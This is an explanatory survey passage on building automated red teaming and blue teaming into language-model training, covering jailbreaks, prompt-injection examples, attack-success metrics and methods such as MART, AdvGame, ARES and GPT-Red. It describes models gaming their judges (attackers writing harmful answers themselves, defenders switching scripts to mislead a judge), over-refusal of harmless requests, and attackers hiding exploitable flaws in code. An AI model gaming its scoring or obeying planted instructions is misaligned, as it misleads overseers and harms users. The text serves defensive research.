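# Building automated red teaming and blue teaming into ordinary model training, and the barriers to adoption

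## Red teaming, blue teaming and how models are trained

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. Blue teaming means defending that system. Both terms passed from the military into computer security, and AI developers now use them more narrowly. The red team looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the blue team changes the model, or the software around it, until those inputs stop working. At first, people did both by hand. In automated red teaming, software, usually another AI model, searches for these inputs. In automated blue teaming, software uses the failures to retrain the model or change its safeguards. A developer who alternates the two, attacking the model again after each repair, is running an attack-and-defence loop.

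### From security to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian side and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified computer systems.

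The official definitions of red and blue teams are still the ones used in security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The blue team defends the organisation's systems against these mock attackers, over a long period and in realistic conditions, and a neutral white team referees. Automated work on AI has the same three roles under other names. The attacker is the model that writes attacks, the defender is the model under attack, and the judge is the program or model that decides whether an attack worked.

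A security red team worries about stolen data or a system that goes down. A language model can also do harm through the text it writes, even when the user has no bad intentions. Microsoft's AI red team therefore plays ordinary users as well as scammers, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Security and AI differ even more in how flaws are repaired. An engineer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix, including the altered images that fool image classifiers, on which researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work. Security has a few such cases too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, but they are closer to the norm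 for language models. A language model's behaviour arises from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining to change one answer can shift others.

This may be part of why red teaming was automated first. *BlueCodeAgent* (2025), a paper on models that write software, describes most red-teaming work as exposing risks without using what it learns, and defensive methods as still limited. According to *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), a person must normally still analyse what the automated attacker found, design a remedy and ship it in the next release. Some recent projects automate this work too. In *A3*, for example, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present an AI agent that repairs safety failures through further training, with little human help.

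### A training run, and where attacks enter it

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones, but does not reliably follow instructions. Everything the developer does to the model after pretraining is called post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to produce similar answers. The developer can include attacks in this training data by pairing prompts known to cause trouble with the answers the model should give.

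The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For open-ended conversation, the score often comes from a preference model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For practical work, it comes from a training environment, which is a task with its inputs, tools and scoring rule. For example, the task might be to book a restaurant table through a browser, and a program checks whether the booking exists.

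Attacks can also occur in these live training environments. The attacker controls part of the environment, perhaps the text of one web page, and the defender is rewarded only if it completes the booking without following the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an automated attacker in scenarios of this kind. A live attacker can adapt to the version of the model being trained, whereas a stored example records an attack on an earlier version.

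The next stage is evaluation, when the developer stops changing the model and measures what it can do and how it fails. Attacks at this stage serve as **a test before release**, and their results are used only to help decide whether to release the model. The test is most useful when its attacks were kept out of training (a held-out test), since otherwise the model may score well because it has seen the attacks before.

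Developers release the model with other protections, such as safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs. They also publish test results. OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6, for example, has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection. After a bad result, the developer can return the model to post-training, add a classifier or restrict access. The developer has fewer options once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone can then run a copy. As Sinha and colleagues note, the developer cannot mitigate flaws in that copy afterwards.

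### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide help its rules forbid. Suppose a school's homework assistant may give hints but never full solutions. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and it writes the play, including the answers. The user is the attacker here, and the model breaks a rule set by the developer or the school.

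The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a pancake recipe, but the web page contains an instruction for any AI reader to praise the site's frying pans, and the assistant adds that praise to the summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a scammer's e-mail carries hidden text that makes an e-mail assistant show its user a malicious link. They explain that the attack works because language models often struggle to distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they should only process.

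*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of all attacks in the test. If the frying-pan line works on 12 recipe pages out of 100, the rate is 12%. But suppose the attacker may try ten different lines on each page, and a page counts as broken if any of them works. If each try has an independent 12% chance of working, the expected rate is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The model is the same in both cases, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed.

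Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because of the word "kill". Any account of an attack-and-defence loop has to include over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Tan and colleagues account for it in the defender's reward, which is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

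### From crowdworkers to repeated rounds

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents human red teaming at scale at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make AI assistants behave badly in conversation. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scored replies during reinforcement learning, so the attacks directly helped correct the behavior they exposed.

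The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them, which limited their variety. Models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the other types showed no such trend. The hardest to attack at any size was a system that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, but it tended to resist attacks by being evasive.

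A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a model as the attacker. It wrote half a million test questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing out offensive replies. The best version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible happened to work. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, and it makes a high success rate weak evidence that an attacker has found many different faults. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that the classifier's blind spots can hide whole types of failure. They suggested repairs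 such as removing certain training examples and blocking certain phrases.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, joined the two halves. The name stands for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, and the work came largely from Meta. They began with about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts, of which some 1,700 went into training, and with two copies of a 65-billion-parameter model, one as attacker and one as defender. Each round ran as follows:

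1. The attacker wrote new prompts resembling those that had succeeded in the previous round.
2. The defender answered them, and two scoring models rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker.
4. Answers that scored well on both counts became training data for the defender.

The defender learned from its own best answers. Few answers were good enough in the first round, so the researchers generated more by adding a safety instruction before the prompt, then trained the defender on those answers.

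After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers to a separate set of hand-written test prompts had dropped from 31.4% to 4.8%. There is some reason to discount that result, because the safety model that judged the answers had also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%, which is the better figure to use. Helpfulness scores on the in-house test fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because too few attacks were succeeding to provide training data for another. Later methods, including TriPlay-RL, use reinforcement learning to train both the attacker and the defender.

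### Why a fixed set of attacks ages

Ge and colleagues tracked results on two fixed tests as well as on the new prompts that the attacker wrote in each round. The table gives the share of answers that the safety model classified as unsafe.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in-house prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fixed, prompts from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
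| Fresh attacks | not given | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Between the first and second rounds, the failure rate on both fixed tests fell by about a third, while fresh attacks succeeded slightly more often. A developer watching only the fixed tests would have missed that increase. Fresh attacks succeeded less often later, so the training carried over to new prompts to some degree, but even at the end they worked about twice as often as the prompts on the in-house list.

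A model can learn to recognise the form of an attack without becoming any more careful about the harm the attack is meant to cause. In the same study, the researchers tried an older method that uses automatic search to add an odd-looking string to the end of a request. It drew the most harmful answers in round one, but lost its effect after a single round of retraining. That retraining brought only a mediocre safety gain against ordinary, naturally worded attacks. The researchers thought the strings were easy to spot because they were ungrammatical and always in the same place.

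Fixed lists also miss whatever their makers did not think to include. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, found up to 195% more safety failures in longer conversations in other languages than with the standard test of single English prompts. New abilities also create new ways to attack a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a large model may understand instructions in an encoding that a small one cannot read. A list made for the small model is unlikely to cover attacks that use that encoding.

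Results from human testers can also contradict a reassuring score. Anthropic's earlier static tests had suggested that showing a model some examples of good conduct was an effective safety measure. But Ganguli and colleagues tested such models with crowdworkers and found them not significantly harder to attack than plain ones.

Fixed tests are still useful because putting the same questions to every model makes the scores comparable. But OpenAI reports that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish one model from the next. According to *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the field still tunes attackers against a fixed target and scores defences against a fixed set of attacks.

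If attacks become outdated as the model changes, the natural remedy is to keep generating new ones while it trains. The technical question is whether developers can do this within an ordinary training run and make the model harder to attack without making it less useful. Even if the largest companies succeed, developers with fewer computers and specialists may not be able to do the same. Companies that have the resources may still choose to use their time and computing power for something else.

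## How attack and defence are trained together

MART alternated between full rounds of attacks and retraining. Newer methods shorten this cycle so that the attacker and defender both change within one training run, sometimes at every step. Both models still produce text and receive scores, as in any reinforcement learning, so the loop can run inside ordinary post-training. The developer has to add an attacker, a judge and rules about which attacks count.

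### One round, step by step

The details vary between methods, but a round usually runs as follows:

1. The program draws a goal from a list. Some goals are harmful requests, and others are harmless requests that resemble them.
2. The attacker writes one or more attacks for that goal. It disguises a harmful request, or rewords a harmless one so that it looks suspicious.
3. A judge rejects invalid attacks, such as a rewrite that no longer asks for the same thing.
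4. The defender answers each remaining attack without seeing the original goal.
5. The judge decides whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
6. The program turns these verdicts into rewards. The attacker gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, and the defender gains when it does the opposite.
7. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of one or both models to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The next round starts from the changed models.

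*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 26,000 goals, half of them harmful and half harmless. One harmful goal was to write a program that deletes government files, and a similar harmless one was to write a program that reads public government files. A defender that refused every request about government files would lose points on the harmless one.

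Step 3 stops the attacker from earning a reward by turning a harmless goal into a harmful request that the defender rightly refuses. Liu and colleagues deduct points for such a rewrite. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, never let such a rewrite win a comparison against a valid attack.

An attack can also span several turns of a conversation. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained some attackers to read each reply and try again, for up to five turns, and scored each turn separately.

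### The objective

The aim is a defender with the smallest possible expected loss under the worst allowed attack. In symbols:

`min_θ  E_g [ max_{a ∈ A(g)}  L(θ, g, a) ]`

Here θ (theta) is the defender's weights, which training may change. The letter g is a goal from the list, and E_g is the average over goals. A(g) is the set of attacks allowed for that goal, and a is one of them. The loss L(θ, g, a) is high if a defender with weights θ tends to answer attack a badly, either by giving harmful help or by refusing a harmless request. A model's answers vary between attempts, so L is an average over possible answers.

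For each goal, the formula takes the highest loss that any attack can cause. It then averages these losses over all goals and selects the weights that make the average as small as possible.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because there are too many possible attacks to try. To approximate it, training pushes the attacker model towards attacks that raise the loss, and the defender trains on those attacks. The resulting defence is limited by how well the attacker finds such attacks, and it covers only the kinds of attack in A(g).

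Liu and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove a safety guarantee that holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If the defender scored below that average on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The defender therefore scores at least zero, the threshold for a safe answer, on every prompt.

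This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates the answer at zero or above, so a defender that refused every prompt would meet it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The theorem gives a reason to train both sides, but experiments are needed to show that the method works.

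### From rewards to changed weights

A raw reward is hard to interpret, because the same score may be excellent for a difficult goal and poor for an easy one. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) deals with this by comparing several attempts at the same goal. Each attempt receives an advantage:

`advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation`

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks for one goal and only the first works, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the first attack and 0.0625 for each of the others. The average of all four is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The successful attack has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failed attack has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

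The algorithm then makes the text of the first attack more likely and the text of the other three somewhat less likely. It limits how much a batch of attempts can change the model and penalises large departures from the model's starting version.

If all four attacks fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set every advantage to zero, and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. This can easily happen in most groups. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of working, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of groups of four contain no success. A similar shortage of successful attacks ended MART's training.

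Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the problem by having the judge give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge also scores the attack prompt itself for coherence and for keeping to the goal, so the attacker gets some feedback even when the defender refuses every time. The program normalises these scores separately before adding them, because a score that varies little would otherwise barely affect the total.

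### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, built by Liu and colleagues, uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. In either role, the model first writes reasoning that its opponent never sees. Its training algorithm, REINFORCE++, is a relative of GRPO. It compares outputs across a whole batch, separately for each role, whereas GRPO compares them within a group of attempts at one goal.

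The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from two open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, as the judge. The main baseline was the same model trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks.

Stored jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts, succeeded 74.2% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before training and 37.2% after it trained against a changing attacker. Training the defender alone lowered the rate only to 50.5%. The abstract claims reductions of up to 95%, which matches the result on a much easier test of plainly worded harmful requests, where the Llama model's failures fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks spread over a conversation remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, an automated system that plans such attacks, still succeeded 66%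 of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 76% before training.

Training on the game alone also made the same model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate in a standard comparison against GPT-4o's answers fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing in 30,000 ordinary prompts with answers from the original model raised the win rate to 38.1%, but reduced the safety gain. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time with the extra data, compared with 27.2% without it.

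### Two separate models

Paulus and colleagues at Meta argue that the attacker and defender should not share weights. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks on request will also be unsafe as a defender, and that the opposing rewards may teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time.

AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful goal as harmless, or a harmless goal as harmful. For harmful goals, the defender should offer safe, related information instead of a bare refusal.

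In AdvGame, the attacker writes two attacks for each goal, and the defender gives two answers to each attack. A judge compares two outputs at a time and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. A running average of recent model versions writes the attacks and answers, which makes training steadier than using the newest version each time.

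Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen2.5-7B defender against new attacks as well as stored ones. PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting an attack, succeeded on 45.0% of goals before training and 7.2% afterwards. GCG, which searches for odd-looking strings of characters, still succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, which probably explains the gap.

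The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows attack success rates on stored prompts from HarmBench, WildJailbreak, and DAN, a collection of jailbreaks named after "Do Anything Now".

| AdvGame variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
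| Newest model version writes the text | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than the judge or the averaging did. A developer who trained two competing models but neglected the judge or the averaging would lose most of the benefit. These results come from one model, so the ranking may not hold for others.

### A trained judge and a trained start

A fixed judge may become less reliable as the attacker and defender change. Tan and colleagues therefore train the judge as a third player in TriPlay-RL. They update the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, and repeat the cycle. The judge learns from the attacks and the defender's answers, which several expert models label by majority vote.

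Training started with 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them, and used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After ten iterations, the largest defender's failure rate fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, two public safety tests. Its scores on reasoning and instruction tests barely changed.

The case for training the judge as a third player is less clear. The largest judge already classified 97.0% of answers correctly before training and reached 98.2% after. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 54.9% to only 64.3%. The published comparisons remove defender training and judge training together, so they don't show how much training the judge contributes.

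Bullwinkel and colleagues report that if both models begin untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against a frozen model, then alternates between the two sides, training each for ten steps at a time. Training the attacker worked much better than simply removing a model's refusals. A Llama model without its safety behaviour succeeded against GPT-4.1 on at most 14.1% of goals, while their best trained attacker reached about 90% in conversations of up to five turns.

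A stronger attacker also produced a safer defender. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 31.7% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender trained with an attacker of the same size, and 21.2% of the time against one trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. In a separate comparison, the average attack success rate was 21.8% when the attacker had been trained beforehand and 32.1% when it had not. The size of this benefit is uncertain because the comparison used only three runs per variant, and results varied widely when the attacker started untrained.

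Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives each study's own measurements before and after training, and the AdvGRPO figures are for its larger attacker. The first four rows are attack success rates on stored prompts, and the last is the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
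| HarmBench | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

The starting figures differ because the studies measured the same model in different ways, so small differences between the columns mean little. But AdvGame's safety gains are much larger than Self-RedTeam's on all four tests, and AdvGRPO's are larger on every test except DAN. Both defenders also refuse more harmless requests.

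### Attacks that become repetitive

Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages mode collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, where the defender trains too, no tactic exceeded 30%. Once the defender learns to resist a tactic, that tactic stops earning rewards, and the attacker has to look for another.

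Tan and colleagues measured the separate effects of the loop and a diversity penalty, which deducts points for resembling earlier successful attacks. The full method scored 0.588 on their diversity measure, where higher means more varied. Removing the penalty lowered the score to 0.514, removing the loop lowered it to 0.156, and removing both lowered it to 0.004. The attacker trained without either succeeded in 98.2% of attempts against one weak model but in no more than 2.8% against Llama 3.1 8B. The full method's attacker succeeded in 85.4% of attempts against the weak model and 6.6% against Llama.

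Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker narrowed to a few framings even when it trained jointly with a changing defender, which may be why the defender still failed on 24.0% of DAN prompts. They tried two techniques that encourage varied word choice. One helped slightly but was difficult to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy in place. An attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways, so they suggest rewarding new strategies instead, or giving the attacker different sets of instructions.

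They did not test the second idea, but it resembles the nine disguises in TriPlay-RL, which also uses a form of GRPO and kept its variety. This suggests that the starting instructions may matter as much as the algorithm, though no experiment has compared the two directly. Another remedy is to train against several defenders, as TriPlay-RL and OpenAI's GPT-Red do, so that a trick that works on only one model earns less reward.

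### A defender that refuses everything

If every goal is harmful, the easiest way for a defender to win is to refuse harmless requests too. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier defence, LLM-LAT, removed nearly all harmful answers from a Llama model but cut the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

All four methods reward useful answers in some way. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also reward the attacker for tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request, so the attacker searches for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. AdvGRPO mixes harmless requests into the defender's training and scores how helpful the answers are. TriPlay-RL rewards a bare refusal less than a safe and helpful answer.

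These rewards do not work equally well on every model. AdvGame's Llama defender answered 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%, while its Qwen defender still answered 94.4%. Private reasoning may help a defender tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Without it, Self-RedTeam answered 52.8% of the harmless requests on Llama, compared with 93.6% for the full method. A developer would need to test the rewards on its own model before trusting results from another.

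### A judge that can be fooled

Both players learn from the judge's scores, so either may learn to earn high scores without deserving them, which researchers call reward hacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to block two examples with simple rules. Some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing an attack, so the program gives zero for outputs laid out like an answer. It also gives the defender zero for switching to a non-Latin script when the goal is in English, because the judge might misread the reply.

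Reward hacking is hard to detect from training rewards alone. When Paulus and colleagues replaced a judge that compared two answers with one that scored each answer individually, training rewards improved for both attacker and defender, but results on separate safety tests got worse. They suggest that picking the better of two answers is easier for a language model than giving consistent scores, though they do not claim that this always holds. A better scoring model might close the gap.

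A second judge can catch some of these errors. Liu and colleagues trained one defender with a different safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, and then scored it with WildGuard. The defender still improved, which makes it less likely that the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard's mistakes. However, two judges can make the same mistakes, and the final measurement also has errors.

### A faulty reward model

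Many developers already use a preference model, also called a reward model, in post-training. If it scores a harmful answer highly, training will reinforce the behaviour the developer wants to remove. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for faults in the reward model and the defender together.

An attacker called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to that prompt. The reward model scores both, while the defender writes an answer of its own for a separate judge to rate from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The program sorts the failures into three types:

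| Failure | Defender's answer | Reward model's score for harmful text | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Safe | Too high | Reward model |
| Type B | Harmful | Correctly low | Defender |
| Type C | Harmful | Too high | Both |

After a successful attack, the program makes that attack's ingredients more likely to appear again. If the judge gives the failure its worst rating and the reward model gives it a high score, the program raises an ingredient's weight by up to 40%, subject to a cap that keeps any one ingredient from dominating. It also raises the weight of the ingredient's wider category, since related ingredients may work too.

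The program first retrains the reward model on the cases it misjudged, then uses the corrected model to train the defender, because otherwise faulty scores would guide the defender's repair. Both stages include ordinary helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Without the examples of harmless requests, wrong refusals rose from 10% to 19%.

Liang and colleagues tested this on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Before the safety training, 75% of Qwen's answers on HarmBench were safe. The same two-stage repair with a general safety dataset of 10,800 examples raised this to 88%. ARES reached 95% with 4,000 examples aimed at the system's own faults. Wrong refusals increased from 7% to 10%.

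Another comparison suggests that repairing the reward model contributed to the gain. Repairing only the defender with 3,000 ARES prompts produced 86% safe answers, while repairing both the defender and the reward model produced 91% with 2,000 examples.

A second search of the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 63.5% in the first. Because ARES ran both searches, the drop mainly shows resistance to the kind of attack it generates. Liang and colleagues did not try to remove the remaining failures, many of which were ambiguous, because they expected that doing so would make the model too cautious. ARES also covers only single prompts in plain text, so its results do not extend to long conversations or models that use tools.

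### Letting running code decide

For some tasks, a program can check directly whether an attack worked. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check in a loop for code security. The attacker changes the code of a real application to complete a programming task while hiding a known type of weakness in it. The defender reviews the change. The program then runs the application in an isolated container and tests whether an existing exploit for that weakness succeeds.

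The attacker's reward is F × (1 − q). F is 1 if the change builds, passes the application's tests, completes the task and contains a working weakness; otherwise it is 0. q is the average confidence that four defenders place in the correct verdict. If q is 0.3, a valid attack receives a reward of 0.7. A change that fools all four defenders but contains no working weakness receives nothing. In 30% of cases, the attacker must write a clean change, so a defender cannot succeed by flagging everything.

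Pahwa and colleagues checked how often a conventional code scanner would have given the wrong verdict. The scanner flagged 35 of the 191 changes that no exploit could trigger (18.3%) and missed 19 of the 409 that had a working exploit. If rewards had been based on the scanner's verdicts, the attacker could have earned points for the false alarms and learned to produce code that only looks dangerous.

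The method also changes which rewards GRPO compares. It keeps four attackers and four defenders, each a small set of extra weights on a shared base model. Two attackers receive the same task and face the same defenders, and the program compares their rewards. If they earn 0.7 and 0.3, their advantages before scaling are +0.4 and −0.4. Every 50 rounds, the program replaces the weakest member with an altered copy or a blend of stronger ones. Removing this replacement and the preference for diversity reduced the range of hiding strategies and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

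Accuracy here is the average of two rates: the share of vulnerable changes that the defender flags and the share of clean changes that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. On four applications outside the training set, the results were:

| Code reviewer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 55.9% |
| Same model after supervised security training | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without further training | 60.4% |
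| Trained against a frozen attacker | 60.8% |
| Trained with one changing attacker | 61.4% |
| Full method | 64.8% |

The 4.0-point gap between the frozen attacker and the full method is stronger evidence than AdvGame provides that training against a changing opponent helps. But the same reviewer scored 87.0% on the application used in training, so most of its skill did not carry over to new software. Its alerts would also need careful checking in practice. If 5% of incoming changes were vulnerable, only 30.7% of alerts would be correct at the setting Pahwa and colleagues examined on the training application.

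Running the code means the reward does not depend on a judge's opinion, but it limits training to weaknesses that someone has already written a working test for. The attacker learns new ways to hide known types of weakness but does not discover new types. The training does not cover flaws that need several steps or that build up over several code changes.

Pahwa and colleagues applied the same algorithm to jailbreaks, training a safeguard classifier instead of a code reviewer. The attack success rate on WildGuardTest was 36.0% without a safeguard, 8.9% with the released version of WildGuard, and 4.6% with their classifier. A written answer cannot be tested by running an exploit, so a frozen classifier assigned the rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that its blind spots still affect training.

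## Automated attacks in production training at large developers

Most of the experiments described so far used small open-weight models. Companies that sell AI models have published much less about their own training runs. OpenAI has published the fullest account. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, an internal model trained to attack other models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. In 2025, Google described an earlier programme for its Gemini models.

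### What GPT-Red may change

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. OpenAI uses the term "indirect" for the kind described earlier, which is planted in an e-mail or a web page. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as an application developer's rule.

For indirect injections, OpenAI lets GPT-Red change either one tool response or a few ordinary files. A tool response is the text that a search engine, calendar or other program returns to the model. GPT-Red cannot change the tool itself or privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding assistant. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of the item it will edit. Its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

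Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits. An attack earns no reward if it rewrites parts of the task that no outsider could reach.

### Trial queries to the defender

Most of the attackers described earlier wrote an attack and received a score for it, but GPT-Red can test drafts first. It submits each draft as a file, and a program inserts the draft into the task and runs the defender. GPT-Red then receives feedback from judges and a record of what the defender did. It often also receives the probability of each word in the defender's output, which can show that a failed attack came close to succeeding.

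GPT-Red can revise the draft and try again, up to a limit, and only the final version counts towards its reward. It can also write code that tests many variants of an attack at once.

To measure the value of these queries, OpenAI tested an attacker with no special training, comparing independent attempts with attempts that could learn from earlier ones, using the same number of queries for each. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from earlier attempts, and this advantage was greatest when it had many queries.

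### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

An attack-and-defence loop needs a large supply of realistic scenarios. OpenAI gets most of them by converting tasks it already uses to teach its models practical skills. The program pauses the defender when it is about to read something untrusted, GPT-Red edits that one item, and the defender continues.

Suppose the defender's task is to list the week's meetings from a calendar. GPT-Red might edit one meeting's description to include an instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender sends the contacts, and the defender gets one if it produces only the list.

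The original task already has tools, files and a scoring rule, so the developer only has to add a place for the attack, a goal for the attacker and a test of whether the attack worked. The developer can also convert tasks it adds later to teach new skills. OpenAI has done this for web browsing, e-mail and calendar services, coding, and functions that outside developers define.

Some of the converted tasks use images. GPT-Red can alter part of a web page that the defender sees as a screenshot, or replace a document with an altered picture of it. A replacement must keep the facts the defender needs, because otherwise the defender might fail for lack of information.

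Direct injections have their own tasks, whose rules code can check, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects a jailbreak that already contains the harmful material and asks for it in another form, such as a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

### Many defenders and one very large run

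OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a range of models up to and including GPT-5.5. It used several defenders because preliminary runs with only one often ended in mode collapse. In one early run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then took the attacks that had beaten one model and replayed them against the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets.

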